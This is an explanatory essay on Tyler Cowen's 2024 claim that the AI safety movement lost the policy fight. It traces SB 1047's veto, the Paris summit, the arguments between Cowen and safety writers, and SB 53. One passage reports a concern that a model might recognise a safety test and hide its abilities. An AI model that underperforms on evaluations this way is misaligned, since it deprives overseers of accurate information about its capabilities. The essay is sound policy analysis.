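# Tyler Cowen's Claim That the AI Doomers Lost the Policy Fight

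## What did Cowen declare, and what had just happened?

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Alex Tabarrok. In May 2024, he declared in his Bloomberg Opinion column that the AI safety movement was dead.

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, campaigners and funders who want policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Many of them care most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Critics call them "doomers", a label for people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction. Many of the people who hold that view reject the label. Much of the movement's early money and staff came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. For years, the AI safety movement mostly produced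 research papers, forum posts and a few small institutes.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, brought warnings about AI risk a much larger audience. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that became known as the pause letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning. No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to.

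The letter did help make the subject respectable. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The movement's standing with governments peaked in November 2023, when Britain invited ministers and company heads to Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI and thinks it could kill everyone, regarded the summits as perhaps the most promising route to international coordination. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he calls the declaration the usual diplomatic drek but credits the meeting with getting the major laboratories to make commitments on their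 own safety policies and with laying the groundwork for new public institutions.

### May 2024: the column

On 15 May 2024, a group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, published a guidance document for federal AI policy. It leaned towards research funding and keeping the American lead. Cowen's column followed six days later, going by the date in the Bloomberg link labelled "AI Safety is dead" in From the New World's *Tyler Cowen*, the notes to a podcast interview with him. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reprinted the column in full. It begins, "May 2024 will be remembered as the month that the AI safety movement died."

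The rest of the column is less absolute. Cowen writes that the movement "probably peaked in March 2023" with the pause letter, which he had thought a bad idea at the time and which "got nowhere". In the last paragraph, he writes that the movement's influence "may have waned". On 23 May, Cowen (2024) posted an extract on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *The death of the AI safety movement?*, this time with a question mark in the title. He added that safety work would continue "under many guises", private and governmental, but that "AI safetyism" had peaked as an intellectual movement.

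Cowen opened by declaring the movement dead, but most of what he went on to write supports only the claim that it was in decline. A movement past its peak, unlike a dead one, can still pass laws, block appointments and train the people who later staff a regulator. Cowen was not against making AI safe, and he thought that work was about to begin "in earnest", through companies releasing systems and repairing them as problems appeared.

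The word "doomers" and the phrase "lost the policy fight" appear in neither text. The phrase is a fair enough paraphrase, since Cowen's first piece of evidence for the death is a Senate policy document. But it doesn't specify what the fight was over, and neither does Cowen. Some in the movement wanted a pause. A larger group wanted binding rules on the companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Nearly everyone in the movement wanted governments to take catastrophic risk seriously when they met to discuss AI.

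On the pause, Cowen was describing something that had already happened, but his timing was awkward for the other two. On 21 May, the date in the column's link, the California Senate voted 32 to 1 to pass SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The second AI summit opened in Seoul the same day, and sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed voluntary safety commitments there. A movement that had died would be unlikely to see both on one day. Cowen's proposed peak, March 2023, also comes before the extinction statement and Bletchley, so it fits the demand for a pause well but official interest poorly.

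In the column, Cowen calls the hundreds of state bills then pending the biggest current obstacles to AI development. He singles out California's, which he says "would require pre-approval for advanced systems". That overstates the bill, which would have required developers to certify the safety of their own models but not to get official approval before training or releasing them. Cowen expected Congress to replace the state bills with something coordinated and "not too onerous", though he was unsure whether the result would be a good law.

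Cowen reportedly returned to the theme after the veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 and the Paris AI summit in February 2025. His documented words on the movement's death date from May 2024, and he should be judged by those. Still, both later events bear directly on whether he was right, and at the time both seemed to confirm his verdict.

### September 2024: the veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill in February 2024. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, published opposition to it early. *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024) is a message from Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, which Cowen posted under Ball's name. Ball argued that the bill served a small group of people who see the wide spread of AI as an existential risk. He also objected that the April text required a developer to swear, under penalty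 of perjury, that its model had no "hazardous capability". Ball thought nobody could honestly swear that of a general-purpose tool, because somebody may always find a bad use for it.

The final bill applied only to models whose training cost at least $100 million and used 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *California's Governor Just Vetoed Its Controversial AI Bill*. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that amount of computing, so in 2024 the bill mainly concerned models that companies were still planning.

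It was also narrow in the harms it addressed. The text listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model had helped someone to make or use;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage;
- the same scale of death or damage from a model acting with little human oversight, where a person who did the same would be committing a serious crime;
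- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Discrimination, deepfakes and job losses, which fill most AI bills, were absent.

The bill required a developer of such a model to write a safety and security plan before training began and to remain able to shut the model down completely. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours to the state attorney general, who could sue companies. The bill also protected whistleblowers employed by developers. During the summer Wiener softened the bill, partly on the advice of the AI company Anthropic. He removed the perjury clause and a proposed new state agency, and limited the penalties the state could seek before any harm had occurred. Ball's strongest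 objection in April therefore no longer applied to the bill that reached the governor.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Ball disagreed about how big a law SB 1047 was because they counted different parts of it. Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, thought it did "remarkably little". He described it as a notice and a safety plan for anyone spending over $100 million on a model, protection for whistleblowers, and the possibility of a lawsuit if a careless company's AI caused a catastrophe, which he presumed the law already allowed. Ball called the bill sweeping in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, the day after the veto. He also counted the identity checks that data centres would have to run on their customers, a new auditing industry with a body to oversee it, and a publicly owned computing cluster, and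 he complained that the public had argued about almost none of this except liability. The duties on developers were modest, and most of the large companies had promised something similar in Seoul, but the bill contained a good deal beyond those duties.

The California Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in late August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 29 to 9. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, remark that the legislature had passed a bipartisan bill on the safe development of AI, which Congress had not managed to do. The lobbying was so fierce that Governor Gavin Newsom said the bill had created its own weather system, according to Communications of the ACM's account of the veto.

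The split crossed party and professional lines. Supporters included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, along with Musk, more than a hundred employees of the leading AI companies, the actors' union and several other unions. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, co-sponsored the bill. Anthropic moved to lukewarm support after the amendments. Opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta and its chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, much of the venture capital business, and a group of Democrats in Congress that included Ro Khanna and Nancy Pelosi. The congressional Democrats' opposition gave a Democratic governor political cover to veto a bill that his own party's legislators had passed by wide margins.

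Newsom vetoed the bill on Sunday 29 September. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #42* quotes two complaints from his message. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system runs in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. This is the case for use-based regulation, which sets rules for particular applications of AI rather than for developing the models. He also wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the state could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

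The two complaints are an odd combination. If the governor thought small models might be as dangerous as large ones, he had a reason to widen the bill, and supporters had chosen the high threshold largely to reassure start-ups. Use-based rules don't address the danger that SB 1047 was about, a model whose capabilities are hazardous no matter who has it. The lobbying seems to have influenced the governor more than the reasoning did, though nobody outside his office can show it.

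Newsom treated the worry as serious in his veto message. In the full text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced with hostile comments, he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers should have to adopt safety protocols. KQED's *California Blinks* notes that he had signed 17 other AI bills that month, and GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* mentions two of them, which protect performers from AI copies of themselves. Even Hyperdimensional predicted more regulation from him, and a year later he signed a narrower law on frontier models.

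The bill's opponents still celebrated. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, opened *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with "We won!" and added that open-source AI had come closer to a major blow than many people realised. That second remark weakens Cowen's claim. In May he had described a cause with no political force left, but by autumn the movement had won majorities in both houses of the legislature in California, the most populous American state and the technology's home. It then lost its most important bill so far to the veto of a governor under pressure from the industry.

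### February 2025: the Paris summit

Donald Trump won the presidency between the veto and the next summit. When he returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Joe Biden's executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. That same week, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at what looked like a fraction of the cost.

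Emmanuel Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, hosted the third summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The French called it the AI Action Summit, whereas the Bletchley meeting had been the AI Safety Summit. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) describes a near-complete turn in the agenda, from safety to competition and economic growth. At Seoul, governments and companies had agreed to use the Paris summit to set thresholds beyond which the risk from a model would be intolerable. Macron used the occasion to announce over €100 billion of AI investment in France and to promote Mistral, the French AI company. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned at Bletchley and chaired by Bengio, was discussed at a side meeting in a hotel, according to the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Mowshowitz quotes.

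Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, traces the change to French ambition, the open-source movement's success in making openness the fashionable cause, and the shock of DeepSeek, which intensified competition with China. Nobody had refuted the case for catastrophic risk in the meantime, but governments had come to care more about other goals. The change fits Cowen's account better than the veto does, since he had argued in May that lawmakers would accept the risks of American AI rather than face Chinese AI without it.

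JD Vance, the American vice-president, gave the speech that people remember. He told the hall he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said the future would be won by building, from power plants to chip factories, and not "by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and suggested that large established firms so often ask for safety rules because the rules protect them. Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, saw the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks and a sign of a three-way rift, with America wanting few rules, Europe writing them and China expanding AI through the state.

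In The Spectator's transcript, *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, Vance adds that he is not dismissing all safety concerns and that his point is about focus. This qualification got little attention, and he did not elaborate on it elsewhere in the speech.

Around sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, summarises the statement's themes as sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and, above all, the future of work. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They made no new commitments on catastrophic risk and did not mention loss of control over AI or its use in making weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity.

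The United States and Britain refused to sign, but their refusals were not one more defeat for safety. A spokesman for the British prime minister said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Taken at face value, he was complaining that the text was too soft on risk. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI instead attributes the decision to Britain's wish to stay aligned with Washington and its long-standing preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Both explanations are probably partly right. The best guide to the American refusal is Vance's speech, in which he was impatient with any talk of restraint. Mowshowitz believes the language of inclusivity put the Americans off, after their own delegation had insisted on leaving existential risk out. If he is right, the United States, which has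 most of the leading AI companies, had the text weakened and then rejected it for unrelated reasons.

Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, the testing body it had set up around the time of the Bletchley summit, the AI Security Institute. By then many others shared the verdict Cowen had given the previous May. On 12 February Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and has no stake in the movement, reached much the same conclusion from the summit alone in *The world is giving up on AI safety* (Lee, 2025). Mowshowitz, who has a large stake in the movement, wrote that the dream of the summits seemed to be dead. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, was more cautious. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, he observed that the consensus on AI had been different in each year from 2022 to 2025, and warned against treating the newest one as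 permanent.

Cowen made a similar claim in the summer of 2026 in The Free Press, an online news outlet. He recalled that when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI, he answered, "Not much." This claim is broader than the one from May 2024 because it covers bankruptcies and market crashes as well as campaigners. It is also slightly more qualified, since he allows that political circumstances will affect the exact speed.

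## What were his reasons, and how did safety writers answer?

Cowen gave two kinds of reason in the May 2024 column. The first concerns power, and covers what Washington wanted, what the companies were doing and what would happen to the state bills. The second concerns whether the danger is real, and there he drew on the stock market, the academic journals and the history of printing. He moves from one kind to the other without marking the change, which matters because a movement can lose every vote and still be right about the risk.

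Mowshowitz answered Cowen by name in *AI #65*, one of his weekly round-ups, writing that the timing of such a claim had rarely been worse. He also reported that Cowen had told him he stood by all of it, despite the question mark on the blog post. Mowshowitz drafted a full-length reply but shelved it, so his answers are spread across several posts. Most other safety writers did not mention Cowen and were responding to the general verdict, after the veto of SB 1047 or the Paris summit, that they had lost.

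### Washington, the companies and the states

Cowen's best political argument is that lawmakers would rather live with the risks of American AI than face Chinese AI without it. He thought Beijing's reckless and secretive conduct early in the Covid pandemic had strengthened that preference. Even a senator who believed everything the movement says about extinction could vote against a pause, because an American law wouldn't stop AI work in China.

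Cowen's evidence was the guidance from Schumer's working group. Mowshowitz reviewed the same document line by line in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)* and was fairly positive about it. He agreed that the senators wanted innovation and an American lead, but he also found most of what safety people had been asking for, stated in ordinary language. The senators encouraged committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and to base rules on what a model can do. They also raised export controls on powerful models, security mechanisms on advanced chips, and the possibility of classifying a sufficiently dangerous model the way the Department of Energy classifies nuclear secrets. Mowshowitz found it "hard not to consider this a win", then said only that it was at least not a loss.

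Mowshowitz's reading was somewhat generous. The words "existential" and "catastrophic" appear once each, in an appendix, and existential risk took up at most part of two of the group's nine forums. The senators also asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation, but left the safety ideas for other committees to consider. The funding request supports Cowen's reading, and the list of ideas supports Mowshowitz's. None of it was binding, so it is weak evidence that the safety movement had won and even weaker evidence that it was dead.

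The China argument is also much stronger against a pause than against requiring a safety plan or a test before release, which American companies could do without losing their lead. By February 2025, Mowshowitz was complaining that officials were applying the argument to everything. He wrote that they would not even ask the laboratories to tell the government about their largest training runs, for fear of losing to China. He doubted that they meant it, since the same administration was threatening tariffs on AI chips and tightening immigration.

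Cowen next cited the companies' behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all released major upgrades that spring, and he said competition would push them further. OpenAI and Anthropic had set up complicated boards with nonprofit elements to keep themselves from producing dangerous systems, but they were racing like the others.

Few safety writers would dispute this description, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. If competition overrides the intentions of the companies that worry most, they argue, promises aren't enough and somebody has to make rules for all of them. Wildeford described the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by racing whatever the others do. Mowshowitz insists it is a stag hunt, where each would rather hold back as long as it trusts the others to do the same. Trust and good information might be enough to solve a stag hunt, while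 a prisoner's dilemma needs enforcement. Mowshowitz thinks voluntary commitments can work if there are only a few companies, they are willing, outsiders can see what they are doing, and governments are ready to step in. After Paris, he thought only the first of these conditions more or less held.

Cowen's worry about the state bills makes sense, because one large state can in effect legislate for the whole country. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that, without a federal law, SB 1047 would have set a de facto national standard.

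Mowshowitz answered people who saw SB 1047 as a grave threat with market evidence, the kind Cowen likes. If the bill endangered AI development, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, should have risen as the bill's prospects fell. On 17 September 2024, after Newsom had spoken of a "chilling effect", its chances on the betting site Polymarket dropped from 46% to 20%. Mowshowitz found no sign of this in share prices, which also moved little on the first trading day after the veto. The test is rough, because some traders may have expected the veto all along, and a threat to the supply of quartz for chip-making makes the second date harder to interpret. It also covers only one bill out of hundreds, though it is the one Cowen singled out.

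### Markets, journals and the printing press

Cowen wrote that share prices were at record highs and that investors were worried about inflation, interest rates and the Middle East, which is not what one would expect if the end of the world were near. The argument is stronger than it sounds, because traders have money at stake, and people who expected to die soon would save less and spend more, which ought to push interest rates up and share prices down. Cowen has also applied the argument to individuals, saying that anyone who thinks AI may well kill everyone should not hold shares, especially in AI companies.

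Mowshowitz does hold them, and he considers this the strangest part of Cowen's case. He says he and Cowen are each baffled that the other can be so confidently wrong. It is hard to infer the risk of doom from share prices, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. An investor who sells everything and turns out to be right dies along with whoever owes him money, after missing the years in which AI companies made a fortune. He could profit if other investors took fright well before the catastrophe, but he would also have to get the timing right.

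Besides, most of the movement doesn't claim that extinction is near. A one-in-ten chance of extinction spread over several decades would be an appalling risk, but it might barely affect share prices. The record highs are decent evidence that investors did not expect disaster soon. They are also evidence that the movement had not persuaded investors, which is again a point about its influence.

Cowen also objected that top scientists were not publishing models in *Science* or *Nature* in which AI brings about the end of the world. The objection has some merit. People who want governments to act on a forecast should show how they reached it, as climate scientists have, and much of the case for AI catastrophe in 2024 rested on informal argument and small laboratory demonstrations. But the day before the column appeared, *Science* had published a paper by Bengio, Hinton and more than twenty others,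 who warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. The paper was a policy essay without a model, so Cowen's statement is correct if read strictly, but it gives the false impression that leading scientists had published no such warnings in leading journals.

His two examples of people who had changed their minds are weaker. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, had signed the pause letter and then published a model in which AI adds very little to world output. Cowen called this "hardly a foreboding of doom", but he also said that Acemoglu was probably underestimating AI, and a forecast that AI will be weak can only reassure someone who believes it. Acemoglu also may not have changed his mind. The pause letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and a person can worry about the first two while expecting little growth.

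The other was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did much to spread the idea of existential risk. Cowen saw a more optimistic position in Bostrom's March 2024 book, *Deep Utopia*. In it, Bostrom asks what would give life meaning if advanced technology had solved humanity's practical problems. He assumes that things go well so that he can ask this, but he doesn't predict that they will. Cowen added that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had shut down for "unknown reasons". The institute had in fact attributed its closure to a long conflict with Oxford's philosophy faculty, which had frozen its hiring and fundraising in 2020. Neither man's case is much evidence of the size of the risk.

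Cowen's argument from history was better. He argued that the people who invented the printing press and the computer settled very few safety questions beforehand, and could not have settled more. Later generations dealt with problems case by case. They didn't solve all of them, and dangerous books did appear, but printing was still a boon. He therefore preferred to release AI and fix it along the way. The Irish Times reprinted the column under the headline *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024).

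Mowshowitz grants part of this. In *AI #65* he says that releasing a model and letting the world attack it is often very informative, though the information may come a bit late. His post on the Schumer guidance lists more than a dozen ways pre-release tests can miss a dangerous ability. For example, a user might later train the model further or connect it to better tools, or the model might recognise the test and hide what it can do. The list supports Cowen's claim that complete safety in advance was never realistic. But it also weakens his remedy, because an ability the tests miss will turn up after release, and nobody can take back a model that the developer has published for anyone to download.

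The disagreement is mainly about whether people will survive the first serious mistake. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, wrote after Paris that most technologies fail in survivable ways, and that he would happily see governments push ahead with fusion, gene editing and space travel. He wanted only superintelligence left alone until somebody had some idea how to handle it. Mowshowitz similarly trusts voluntary promises and liability law as long as people can correct their errors, and expects AI to move beyond that point. Cowen does not address this objection in the column. His precedents show that trial and error works when the errors are small enough to learn from. They can't show that AI's errors will be small, and they couldn't include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

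### "It's over"

The safety writers mostly agreed with Cowen about who had lost. Mowshowitz opened his post on the veto with "It's over", an internet catchphrase, but by the end of the post he was saying that the matter was far from over. He used the phrase again about Paris, less playfully, and by then he thought the window for regulation might already have closed, especially at the federal level. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, described the veto as a fight that the people had lost to the tech companies.

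Others had already pointed to gains from the fight. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the veto disappointing but said he was not discouraged. He thought the bill had brought together a broad bipartisan coalition, moved AI safety towards the mainstream, and made developers more aware that a court might hold them liable if they failed to take reasonable care. Wiener called the veto a setback that left the most powerful companies under no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and he repeated that voluntary commitments rarely work out well for the public. But he said California was "not going anywhere" and that the debate had forced the big laboratories to specify what protections they could offer.

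Campaigners say this sort of thing after every defeat, so the statements prove little, but the coalition is easier to check. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* quotes the sponsors' press release, which lists more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women, Parents Together and the Latino Community Foundation, as well as the scientists, AI company employees and unions. Allies like these were new to a movement that had consisted largely of researchers and their funders.

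Polls also showed public support for the bill. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, had published polls showing large majorities in favour, but opponents complained that it had loaded the questions. The institute then wrote a new version with Dean Ball, who opposed the bill, and put the arguments for and against in random order. In the new poll, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it, compared with 59% and 20% in the institute's earlier poll. Support was 68% among Democrats, 58% among independents and 53% among Republicans. After hearing both sides' arguments, 54% of respondents agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents.

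The joint wording is a better answer to the complaint about bias than any defence the institute could have offered. Still, Mowshowitz concedes that most voters had barely thought about the subject, and Ball held that popularity doesn't make a bill good. Newsom could evidently ignore the majority without serious consequences. Ball suspected that he announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice, and Mowshowitz took the timing as a sign that the governor knew the bill was popular.

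### Choosing allies

If the narrow bill had failed despite majority public support, a wider bill was an obvious next step. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular among effective altruists, asked whether people worried about extinction should now join a "popular front" for a single large bill that would also cover disinformation, AI ethics, and the concerns of unions and actors.

Such an alliance had already begun. SB 1047 included a publicly owned computing cluster, an idea that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who supported the bill, traces to Economic Security Project Action in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*. He describes the group as a generic progressive nonprofit from outside the safety movement. It wanted the benefits of AI shared widely, and apparently somebody made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety movement's. In the campaign's last weeks,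 Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union. Ball noted in Hyperdimensional that some of those actors dismissed catastrophic risk altogether and supported the bill because they disliked AI.

Ball thought the movement could easily become one more left-wing cause, and that this "could even work", but he hoped it would not become one. Although he had fought SB 1047, he regarded safety people as long-term friends of technological progress, since most of them are pro-science, optimistic about technology in general and wary of heavy state intervention. He wanted to look for a consensus with them before they formed other alliances. Mowshowitz said he agreed "110%", and warned that the chance would pass. He accepted that politics requires compromise, including stricter rules on deepfakes or copyright than he would choose. But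 he ruled out supporting a bill because it was destructive, which opponents of SB 1047 had accused its supporters of doing.

The movement never settled whether to ally with other opponents of AI. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a critic's account, describes some members who denounce those opponents as Luddites, some who favour alliances of convenience, and many in between. The critic also observes that people with smaller worries than extinction soon took over the name "AI safety". Transformer's later piece, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, disagrees with Ball and suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

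The choice affects how to judge Cowen's claim, which was about an intellectual movement. If the movement's policies later passed with the votes of people who mainly feared for their jobs, he could be right that the movement lost but wrong about its policies.

### What each side predicted

Cowen made two forecasts that events can test. He predicted that Congress would replace the state bills, so it would count against him if state laws on frontier models stayed in force with no federal law to replace them. He also claimed that the movement had already peaked. This is harder to measure, but the movement would refute it if it later won more laws, attention or support than it had in March 2023.

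The gloomiest forecast from the safety side was close to Cowen's. *SB 1047 gets vetoed*, a post on LessWrong, the forum where many safety researchers write, warned that there might be no second attempt. Bills that return every year until they pass usually have a dedicated and influential interest group behind them, and the writer did not think AI safety counted as one. The writer also did not expect other states to copy a bill that had failed. Wiener was promising the opposite.

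Mowshowitz predicted that the winners would regret their victory, and called it potentially one of the biggest regulatory own goals in history. He expected the use-based regulation that Newsom preferred to grow into a long, vague list of things anyone deploying a model must do or prevent, often with no allowance for reasonable care. He thought these rules would most hurt small companies and academics, whom SB 1047 had left alone, and would do nothing about a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

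He had an early example in AB 2013, which Newsom had signed that month. From January 2026 it would require developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether any of it was under copyright, with no exception for open models. Ball shared the fear. He pointed to California's rule that would-be state contractors must document all their uses of generative AI, and thought Western policymakers were moving towards the same requirement for everyone without realizing it. The forecast would be wrong if use-based rules stayed few and light, or if the companies that fought SB 1047 never had reason to regret its defeat.

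After Paris, Mowshowitz expected that governments, if they acted at all, would probably do so after a crisis, hastily, on poor information and without the institutions they had declined to build. He allowed that the course could change "in quite a hurry" as AI became more capable. Wildeford's warning that the Paris consensus might not last did not depend on a crisis. If governments were still talking about AI in 2026 as Vance had in February 2025, Wildeford would be wrong.

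## Did American law and politics bear him out?

Cowen's May 2024 column claimed that Washington would sooner speed AI up than slow it down, and that a federal law would replace the rush of state bills. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that such rushes had "typically led to federal consolidation". The first claim held up very well until the summer of 2026 and fairly well after that. The second has so far failed, though Republicans in Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to make it come true.

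Neither result shows how much the safety movement mattered. AI laws also pass because of accidents, lost jobs, concern for children's safety or fear of China, so it helps to know who pushed for each one.

### Washington chose speed

Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order in January 2025 was the first confirmation of Cowen's claim. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy, and he told officials to undo anything done under the old order that stood in the way. The Republican platform had promised the repeal, so the movement could hardly have prevented it once Trump won the 2024 election.

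In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had set up the institute to test advanced models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre nevertheless kept much of the testing. Under voluntary agreements with the companies, it continued to examine models for the help they could give with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The movement had worried about those dangers for years, but the tests probably survived because defence officials worry about them too.

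The administration's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025, along with three executive orders. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026), a hostile account, describes the orders as clearing the way for AI infrastructure, attacking "woke AI" and promoting exports. The plan also told agencies to fund research on how models work internally and how to control them, and to evaluate the most capable ones for national security risks. Safety researchers had long asked for both, but neither measure restricted companies.

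Meanwhile, the government was becoming a large customer. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the agreements as an achievement.

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order aimed at state AI laws. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. He threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with those burdensome laws. He also asked for a draft federal law that would preempt state AI laws, meaning it would override or bar them.

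Only the draft law could have overridden the state laws completely, since a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. To win in court, the task force would have to persuade judges that a state law burdens commerce between states too heavily, or that it conflicts with federal law. Congress had passed hardly any laws on frontier models that a state law could conflict with. The commerce argument had also become harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farmers lived outside California.

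The December order therefore supports Cowen's first claim but counts against his second. Trump tried the courts because Congress had twice declined to do what he wanted.

### Congress refused to clear the field

Congress first refused to restrict state AI regulation in the summer of 2025. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on such regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate's weaker version would only have denied states that regulated AI access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even so, senators removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*). Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

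The margin exaggerates the opposition. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's champion, had agreed on a weaker version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. She then abandoned the deal, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), and Cruz voted with her to strike the provision. Once it was going to fail, few senators had any reason to defend it publicly.

Most of the moratorium's opponents were worried about things other than extinction. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* quotes Blackburn as saying that the provision could let big technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who co-sponsored the amendment, mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that a majority of Republican governors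 had signed a letter of protest, and that parents whose children had died after harm online also lobbied senators. Safety groups campaigned on the same side, but the moratorium would probably have failed without them. This was the "popular front" that Wiblin had asked about, and the safety movement was a junior member of it.

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new preemption language. House leaders hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December, days before Trump signed his order.

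### What California recovered

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at a frontier model law, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed the first, SB 1047. The state senate approved the final text by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The margin was almost the same as for SB 1047, so support in the legislature had barely changed. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models, and their June 2025 report emphasized transparency most. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines to suit the governor.

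The law firm Goodwin describes SB 1047 as stricter than SB 53 in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Comparing SB 1047 with the text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) shows which requirements were weakened or dropped.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models costing at least $100 million and using over 10^26 operations | Developers of models using over 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
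| Safety plan | Required before training | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable | Allowed; the developer must publish a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
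| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Internal use | No separate reporting | Large developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Customers of data centres | Identity checks for large training runs | No such duty |
| Public computing cluster | Included | Included, beginning with a group to plan it |

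With SB 53, the movement gave up the power to stop a release. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued in court that a company should never have released a model. SB 53 instead lets a company set its own standard and requires it to be honest about whether it met that standard. The penalties are at most $1 million, which is small for companies of this size (BillTrack50, 2025).

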